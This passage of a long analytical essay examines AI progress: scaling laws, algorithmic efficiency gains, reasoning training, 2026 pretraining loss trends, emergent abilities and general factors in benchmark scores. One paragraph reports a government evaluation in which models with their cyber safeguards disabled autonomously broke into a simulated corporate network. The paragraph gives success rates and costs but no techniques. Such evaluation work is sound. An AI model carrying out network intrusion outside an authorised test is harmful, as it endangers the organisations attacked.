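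Hoffmann and colleagues also corrected Kaplan's advice on how to use additional computation. With ten times the computation, Kaplan's results suggested making the model about 5.5 times as large and training it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team found that model size and training text should each grow about 3.2 times. They showed this with Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla did better with the same amount of training computation because it was trained on more than four times as much text.

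While the design stays the same and budgets grow steadily, the law predicts that loss will fall steadily, though particular skills can still change abruptly. A new insight can alter the curve by lowering *k*, which saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, or by raising *b*, which saves a growing proportion as models get larger.

### Dividing up the gains

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared more than 200 language models to estimate how much less computation later ones needed for the same performance. Its estimate was the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. At that rate, efficiency doubled about every eight months on average, but the average could come from hundreds of small steps or a few large ones.

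Gundlach and colleagues removed the improvements in a small modern transformer one at a time and found that most had saved less than half the computation. The gains also overlapped. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at that scale, whereas multiplying the separate savings gave an estimate of 21.7 times.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly easy level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to 2023 training budgets gives the following breakdown.

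| Source of the gain | Efficiency gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Hoffmann's balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Smaller changes that help equally at any scale | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All of these together | About 3,360 times | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, the shares use logarithms, and the transformer's share is log 352 ÷ log 3,360. Without the transformer, the gains in the other two rows multiply to a little under tenfold, close to Byrnes's estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

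This is the best evidence that a few insights produced most of the progress, but it depends on extending the curves far beyond any model the team trained. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time learning to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, and the first two rows still accounted for most of the gain. Their total is about 6.5 times smaller than Ho's, and better data or many small improvements that they did not test may explain the difference.

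The transformer was a large advance but probably not an extreme one by the standards of AI Impacts. Ho and colleagues put its value at about 60-fold. At their overall rate of 2.8-fold a year, that is 4 years of progress. The overall rate includes the transformer itself, however. If the remaining gain of about 370-fold was spread over ten years, the rate without it was 1.8-fold a year, and the transformer was worth about 7 years:

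log 60 ÷ log 1.8 ≈ 7

Even that gain arrived gradually, because its size depended on how much computing power developers used. The computing power used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of modern transformers trained with growing amounts of computing power would seem to improve in efficiency by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a plain transformer trained with the same amounts. The transformer, a single discovery from 2017, can therefore look like years of steady invention.

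### Better data and many small changes

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) seems to favour the many-tools view. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

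Much of the improvement in data came from selection. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 one drew on a scrape of the whole web, and its makers trained a program to pick the text that would help a model most.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Patel and Han began with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their period starts after the switch from LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues kept the data fixed, so they could not measure the effect of better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* takes seriously both the possibility that most measured progress came from data and the possibility that much of it came from a handful of changes that help more at scale. It warns that some estimates could change almost tenfold under different assumptions.

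Patel and Han's two gains would multiply to 44, but they measured the complete 2025 package as only about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 one. Their models were also tiny by current standards. They suspect that careful text selection matters less for large models, which have more room for mediocre data. They also suspect that recipe improvements matter more for large models, because many of these improvements exist to stop very large training runs from failing.

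A public competition shows small improvements more clearly. Entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of loss as fast as they can on eight high-end chips. According to *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. On average, each record was less than 5% faster than the one before (1.046^77 is about 32). The third record brought a much larger improvement than most. It introduced Muon, a new way of adjusting a network's parameters during training, which developers later used in some very large models.

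The competition shows how much small changes can achieve when everyone pursues the same target. But the list contains only successes, and many of the tricks may not help a model thousands of times larger. Nobody replaced the transformer, so all 77 records came from refining an insight the contestants already had.

### Training models to reason

A second candidate for a major insight arrived in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. This training starts with a model that has already learned to predict text. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a sum or a program that must pass tests. Training then makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Models trained this way write longer chains of reasoning and often catch their own mistakes.

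The switch to reasoning models brought large gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model from OpenAI. The two had roughly the same loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and Lorica credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved capability as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation would. At Ho's rate, that is a little over two years of progress. Reasoning models also cost much more to run, because they write much more text.

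Reinforcement learning was an old idea, and it worked here partly because ordinary models had become good enough. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) points out that a model must sometimes succeed before its successes can be rewarded. If it has a 5% chance of solving a problem, 64 attempts have a 96% chance of including a correct one. If it has a 1 in 100,000 chance, 64 attempts will include a correct one less than 0.1% of the time, and the model learns almost nothing. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because every game of Go has a winner. Language models first needed years of improvement from more text and computing power, so reinforcement learning complemented the earlier training methods.

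Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI also notes that developers made several changes within a few months, including letting models use more computing power on each answer, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the speedup.

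In late 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observed that the best models on Epoch AI's main capabilities index began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, with roughly steady progress before and after the change (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*). The acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed a similar acceleration only in late 2025. A single insight, large-scale reasoning training, could explain both changes if Anthropic adopted it later than OpenAI.

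*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, instead thinks AI's help with research is probably responsible for most of Anthropic's recent speed-up. METR estimates that the company's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. nostalgebraist replies that OpenAI had a speed-up of the same size in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. This suggests that something else may explain Anthropic's speed-up too, but the two could have different causes.

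In either case, reasoning training seems to have changed the rate of progress rather than produced one huge jump. If the rate doubles, a forecast based on the old trend is one year behind after one year and two years behind after two.

### The fall in loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published its pretraining results for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well each model predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code, which none of them had trained on. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that it is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, then averaging the results.

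GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. In terms of the typical probability given to the correct token, these scores correspond to 37%, 40% and 47%:

e^(−0.99) ≈ 0.37, e^(−0.91) ≈ 0.40, e^(−0.76) ≈ 0.47

Most of the improvement is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lowers loss by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old one:

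0.117 ÷ 0.022 − 0.75 ≈ 4.6 years ahead of the trend

This result is striking because, under a scaling law with fixed constants, each tenfold increase in computation reduces loss by less than the last. For loss to fall faster, developers must have added computing power much more quickly, improved the design or data, or done both.

The published figures don't separate the effect of larger training runs from that of more efficient ones. OpenAI's chart has only dates on its horizontal axis. Raschka wished for the same chart with training computation on that axis, which would separate the two effects.

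The simplest proposed explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, pretraining had improved very little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research to much larger runs. As evidence, gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, many ordinary improvements arrived together, and no new insight was necessary. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to know that it is true.

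AI may also have sped up the research, as METR believes happened at Anthropic. OpenAI may have found an important new method that it has not described. Part of the bend could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports doubts about whether the figures correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. He also reports a suggestion from the philosopher Toby Ord that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is unlikely, though the sample of code was small.

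Broader tests do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss departed from its trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that pretraining loss leaves out this gain and everything else a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's.

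Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one. If the fall in 2026 came from a backlog of research, the fast rate should end when the backlog runs out. If it came from AI helping with research, the rate could increase further.

### Few insights, slow returns

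Pachocki says modern AI's various methods mostly draw on one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. The history largely supports him. Attention, training on vast amounts of text, and reinforcement learning for reasoning account for much of what current systems can do, and all three apply across many subjects. This is closer to Yudkowsky's guess of about ten deep insights than to Hanson's comparison of the mind to a city.

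The gains arrived gradually, which is closer to what Hanson expected. Developers needed years to build bigger data centres, collect and filter text, and keep very large training runs stable. Patel and Han argue that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of computing power usable. So the single-core view can be roughly right that a few insights drove progress in this period, but wrong that the gains would arrive suddenly.

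The slow returns may also limit what a future insight could do by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which capability would not jump until computing power caught up, even if automated researchers found a much better algorithm. But this limit is weaker if most gains come from data. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could improve training data by trying many versions and testing the results.

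In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks the limit is small in practice because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and budgets change little in that time. In his invented example, a company triples its training budget in a year and trains a model that would have needed 3.3 times as much computation with the old methods. If the company tested the new methods on the old budget, the gain would still be 2.5-fold. He wants AI companies to publish real values for both figures, since they would show how much of each year's progress would remain if computing power stopped growing.

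## How one trained network comes to hold many skills

A language model learns most of what it knows by predicting the next token, but predicting different tokens takes very different skills. Finishing a sum takes arithmetic, and finishing a detective story may take some understanding of why people lie. A single training procedure could therefore produce a network with thousands of separate skills. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked out what would follow if networks did learn this way.

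### Common skills first

The model makes three assumptions. First, knowledge comes in indivisible units, called quanta, and a network has either learned a given unit or not. A unit could be a fact, an algorithm or a skill such as continuing a list of numbers. Second, networks learn the most useful units first. Third, the usefulness of a unit depends on how often it helps with a prediction, and this frequency follows a power law. The chance that a token depends on the *k*-th most common skill is proportional to:

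k^(−(α+1))

If α is 1, a network needs the second skill a quarter as often as the first, and the tenth a hundredth as often.

Suppose that each token depends on only one skill, and that learning a skill removes the same amount of error each time the network uses it. After *n* skills, the avoidable loss that remains comes from all the skills the network has yet to learn. Adding up their frequencies gives:

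remaining loss ∝ Σ_(k>n) k^(−(α+1)) ≈ ∫_n^∞ k^(−(α+1)) dk = n^(−α) ÷ α

The remaining loss therefore falls roughly as n^(−α). When α is 1, doubling the number of skills halves it.

| Skills learned (α = 1) | Avoidable loss remaining | Share of the remainder that the next skill removes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 0.30% | 0.5% |

Each skill appears abruptly, but after the first hundred or so, no single skill changes the network's total loss much. A chart of total loss would therefore look smooth.

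This could explain the scaling laws. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network twice as large can hold twice as many skills, so loss falls along the same power law as the network grows. The network also needs more training text to learn rarer skills. If α is 1, the 200th skill comes up a quarter as often as the 100th, so learning twice as many skills takes four times as much text.

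If the quantization model is right, a mind could consist of many specialised tools without its builders having to discover as much as the many-tools view implies.

### Testing the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on 500 artificial puzzles. In each puzzle, a small network received 100 binary digits and had to work out whether the number of 1s in three particular positions was odd or even. The positions differed from puzzle to puzzle, and some puzzles came up much more often than others. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly from the most common to the rarest, while their average loss fell along a smooth power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers designed the data to have the structure their theory requires.

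The evidence from real text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia, a family of openly available language models of different sizes. Loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but more often it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on many skills, each of which helps a little. But gradual learning would produce the same pattern, and they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also used only one training run for each size, so some of the sharp drops could be due to chance.

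Michaud and colleagues then tried to identify the skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that depended on similar parameters. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 1.24, while the loss curve implied 1.08. The two figures agree within the uncertainty, which they put at 0.2 or more. But this is a very loose test, because a small change in the exponent greatly changes how many skills a network needs. To halve its remaining loss, a network would need about 4,200 times as many skills at 1.08, but only about 18 times as many at 1.24.

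Later research has looked for sudden changes that the average loss hides. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) tracks the loss on individual examples and separates the effects of different changes to the parameters. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), splitting up the loss this way does reveal such changes.

The assumption that skills are independent looks more doubtful. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* also cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the discrete skills but proposes that they are learned one after another, like falling dominoes, so the number learned grows in proportion to training time. In the original model, each new skill takes longer to learn because it is rarer. If some skills depend on others,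 a valuable one could arrive late and make many earlier ones more useful.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had noticed sudden gains in particular skills before anyone proposed the quantization model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit sums right, but the version with 13 billion parameters did much better. Four- and five-digit sums required 175 billion parameters.

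A model's failure at a task may not require a new insight to fix. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings in context, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without such a redesign.

The LessWrong post *emergent abilities of large language models linkpost* describes the paper as strong evidence that language models often make surprising jumps. The poster reached this view despite having argued against the idea that intelligence is a single thing and that AI will suddenly cross a threshold into it.

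Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mainly from how researchers scored the models. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and an answer has *L* digits, its chance of getting the whole answer right is roughly:

accuracy ≈ p^L

If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its accuracy on five-digit answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Steady improvement on each digit therefore looks like a sudden gain in arithmetic. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers by the number of wrong digits, the jump disappeared. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

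Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, loss improved in small models while the usual scores stayed near chance. They pointed out that this improvement still didn't show when the usual scores would start to rise.

However, changing the score does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that models began to improve on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions only after their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when they were scored by the probability they gave to the right answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same point in training.

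The most useful explanation of sudden jumps so far involves luck in a model's random starting point. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random starting points to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some models generalising well and others poorly. The share that generalised well rose gradually with size. If 10%, 50% and 90% of runs succeed at three successive sizes, a company that trains one model of each size will probably see a sudden jump, even though the chance of success rose steadily.

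Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a real language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They randomised its last layers 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around or above the level of guessing. The two groups remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the split was not an artefact of scoring. The groups differed mainly in a modest skill, whether a copy had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format.

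Even the odds of success can rise abruptly as networks grow. In the addition task, no model succeeded below a certain size, and a group of successful ones appeared once the networks had three layers.

The dispute is narrower than it was, but it isn't settled. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. The evidence now counts against both simple accounts, since some jumps are real but a model's size does not always determine when they happen.

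### From never to always

Pass/fail results can change abruptly from one model to the next. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range*, which reports on whether three OpenAI models could break into a simulated company network without human help. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the test had a misconfiguration.

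These success rates don't measure how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to succeeding. They also don't reflect the improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, since both scored 100%. The median successful run fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, and its cost fell from $429 to $168.

AISI had published a more detailed measure for an earlier, easier network. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, took over that network in only 3 of 10 attempts but completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. A similar count for the harder network might show whether the older model nearly succeeded or barely started. The pass/fail result matters either way to a company defending a network, because an attacker who completes most of the steps may still fail to take control.

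### A copying mechanism and a collection of rules

Researchers can also look inside a trained network to see what it has learned. One of the best-understood mechanisms involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that separately weigh earlier tokens. Suppose a story mentions "Captain Zorvane" and later uses the word "Captain" again. One head has already marked each token with the one before it, so "Zorvane" is marked as following "Captain". A second head, called an induction head, finds the token with that mark and copies it.

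This mechanism is very general, since it works on names, computer code or numbers that the model has never seen before. Michaud and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Catherine Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in many language models and showed that the heads form suddenly during training.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how models learn this kind of copying, using Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each size. In one task, a model had to continue a sequence of numbers that had appeared earlier. Some of the smallest models never learned to do it, while all the models of the two largest sizes did. The skill appeared at unpredictable times, but usually earlier in larger models. In the run the paper plotted, the probability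 of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of the 143,000-step run, these copies were 1,000 steps apart.

To find the cause, the researchers took the attention patterns from just after the skill appeared and put them into the copy of the model saved just before. Replacing the patterns in up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model could already do the rest of the job and lacked only the right attention patterns, which makes this a small example of complementarity.

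Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on puzzles where the correct attention pattern was known. Without guidance, the networks made no progress for long periods and then improved in sharp steps. When the researchers guided attention towards the correct pattern, the networks learned smoothly and almost at once. A different architecture also found the pattern for one of the puzzles about ten times as efficiently as a transformer. This last result comes from only one artificial task, but it suggests that a better design could make some skills appear sooner.

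Arithmetic seems to work differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced which neurons language models used for simple sums and found a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a pattern in the numbers and make matching answers more likely. For 47 + 38, one rule might boost answers that end in 5 and another might boost answers in the eighties. Only 85 fits both. A model can therefore be good at sums without having learned the method taught in school. The same training procedure produced both this collection of narrow rules and the general copying mechanism.

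### Separate parts for language and reasoning

Language models seem to develop some of the same divisions as the human brain. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks: eight on language, 20 on formal reasoning (such as arithmetic, logic and code), nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning.

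For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They used the differences in the model's activity to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the answer, then selected the top 0.1% for each task. Two tasks in the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different areas.

They then disrupted the neurons selected for one task and tested the model on another.

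| Area of the disrupted neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in that area | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Disrupting the language neurons led to grammatical mistakes but left most of the reasoning intact, while disrupting the physical-reasoning neurons produced fluent sentences with wrong conclusions.

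Nobody had programmed the models to divide up skills this way. Brains might specialise partly to save energy, because active neurons use a lot of it, but training does not penalise activity in these models. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons stop skills from interfering with one another, particularly during learning. The much weaker GPT-2 separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, so the finer divisions may develop only as a model learns to do the tasks.

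This weakens the argument that specialised parts imply many separate discoveries. It does not show that human specialisation arose the same way, especially since these models learned from text written by people.

The divisions are also incomplete. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) tested 20 language models and found that reasoning about other people's thoughts uses some of the same machinery as working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Han and colleagues report that earlier attempts to find separate reasoning units had mixed results. Their own grouping is also open to question, because they put logic with arithmetic, while the brain scans by Kean et al. suggest that deduction belongs elsewhere.

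Han and colleagues also looked only at neurons in the layers that process each token separately. They did not examine attention heads, so a general mechanism like the induction head would not have appeared in their results.

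## Why AI benchmark scores rise together

A language model that does well on one test usually does well on others, even though language models develop partly separate mechanisms for language and for several kinds of reasoning. Researchers have applied the statistics of human mental testing to AI benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for comparing AI systems, and found a general factor that is often stronger than the one found in humans. A single underlying ability would produce such a factor, but so would differences in the models' size, age or budget.

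### The general factor in AI scores

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models from a public leaderboard. They started with 3,862 and removed those that looked like slight variations of one another. Scores on all 12 tests correlated positively, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

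Some of the difference from humans comes from the tests. AI benchmarks can have thousands of questions, and models don't get tired, so little random error weakens the correlations. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also unusually alike. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and none measured spatial ability. The three tests of specialist knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they measured almost the same thing. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four distinct abilities beneath the general factor, but found only one, which combined reading with specialist knowledge.

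Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. The gap between 66% and 75% may be mostly a matter of method, because Ilić and Gignac assigned some of the shared variance to their second factor. By the formula for a first principal component, 12 tests with an average correlation of 0.73 give:

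(1 + 11 × 0.73) ÷ 12 ≈ 75%

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a lower figure of about half, from newer and more varied benchmarks that include video, programming and operating a computer. The analysis filled in many missing scores with estimates from similar models. It also found a weaker second component, of borderline statistical significance. Models that rank high on it are good at long tasks but worse at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness".

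### One scale for models and benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns the general factor into a single score for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Every model has a capability, *C*, and every benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, on the same scale. The expected score is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 130 will score 12%, one at 140 will score 50%, and one at 150 will score 88%.

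The method can compare models that have never taken the same benchmark. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 50% on a hard one. A third model scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.2, the hard one must be 10 points more difficult, so B is 10 points more capable than A.

Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, which cover only about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

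The method assumes that one number can describe a model, so the index can't be evidence that models have a single ability. The formula's accuracy is more informative. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

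A common scale also makes it easier to look for a general jump. In data up to late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved steadily and without a sudden leap, though the rate of improvement nearly doubled in spring 2024. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, but the result fits the 2024 speed-up that nostalgebraist described. So even if a single ability lies behind the scores, it has so far grown without a large discontinuity.

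Epoch AI has since added separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have been stronger at software engineering and weaker at mathematics than is typical for their general scores. The mathematics gap was less than one point for the recent models Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

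Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales each domain's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The domain indices therefore can't show whether AI as a whole is improving faster at programming than at mathematics, though they can show that one company's models have a different balance of skills from another's.

A single scale works even less well for comparing AI with people, because the order of difficulty is different for each. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models do well on the science questions and badly on the puzzles.

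### Removing the effects of time

Newer models do better than older ones at nearly everything, so benchmark scores will correlate strongly in any sample that covers many years. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own comparison, in which the median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for those in different fields.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer tried to remove this effect. The main analysis covered 19 models and five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions). The first principal component captured 90% of the variance in scores. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model scored above or below it. The first component of these remainders captured 77% of their variance.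 Models that scored above the trend on one benchmark therefore tended to score above it on the others.

Krakauer also compared models from different periods, using the same benchmarks without GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period includes the first reasoning models. Krakauer's explanation is that companies had all been improving their models in the same way, by making them larger and using more data, and then began to specialise.

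The 64% figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer acknowledges that no statistical test can confirm the change in structure. Even if the four benchmarks were unrelated and the scores were random, the first component would capture a little over 60% of the variance on average, because four models can differ in only a few independent ways.

A comparison of the first two periods, using all five benchmarks and seven models from each period, gives better evidence of a decline. The general factor's share fell from 92% to 77%. When Krakauer shuffled the scores to see what chance would produce, the share exceeded about 58% only one time in 20, so both periods had a real general factor. But this test doesn't show that the factor weakened. The second period was about half as long, and average scores had risen from 59% to 80%, so its models probably differed less in overall ability, which would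 by itself weaken the factor.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, such as models gaining knowledge at the expense of programming skill. The evidence is that most correlations between benchmarks become negative after the first component is gone. But the subtraction itself makes them negative. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero, and a model that is above zero on one benchmark must be below it on another. The average correlation that remains should then be about:

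−1 ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.25

Krakauer's figure is −0.24. The pattern within these correlations is more useful because it suggests some narrower abilities beneath the general one. Competition mathematics still correlates with advanced science, and school mathematics with programming.

### Removing the effects of size

Larger models also tend to score higher across benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac found a rank correlation of 0.62 between parameter count and general factor score, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters.

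In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) examined scores on 19 tasks, including logic puzzles, understanding dates and spotting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after subtracting the score that each model's size would predict. Size therefore explains part of the general factor, but models of the same size still differ in ways that affect many tasks at once.

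Kearns argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores largely reflects model size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors combined. A new analysis that controlled for size instead found two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the explained variance.

The comparison supports that conclusion less well than it seems to, because the new analysis not only allowed for size but also stretched the scores near the top and bottom of each test, where a given improvement is harder to see. When Kearns stretched the scores without allowing for size, the two largest factors had almost the same shares, 41% and 37%. Stretching the scores, rather than allowing for size, therefore seems to have split the dominant factor. A reasonable change in method can nearly halve the general factor's share, which is a reason to distrust any exact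 percentage for it.

If size does cause much of the factor, it would be a general resource, like processing speed in people, and developers could buy more of it rather than having to discover a mechanism.

### Two worlds with the same correlations

In its analysis of Claudiness, Epoch AI describes two worlds that could each produce a dominant general factor. In the "deep" world, one ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities, and each requires separate work. Models improve at all of them because customers want them all and developers pay for the work.

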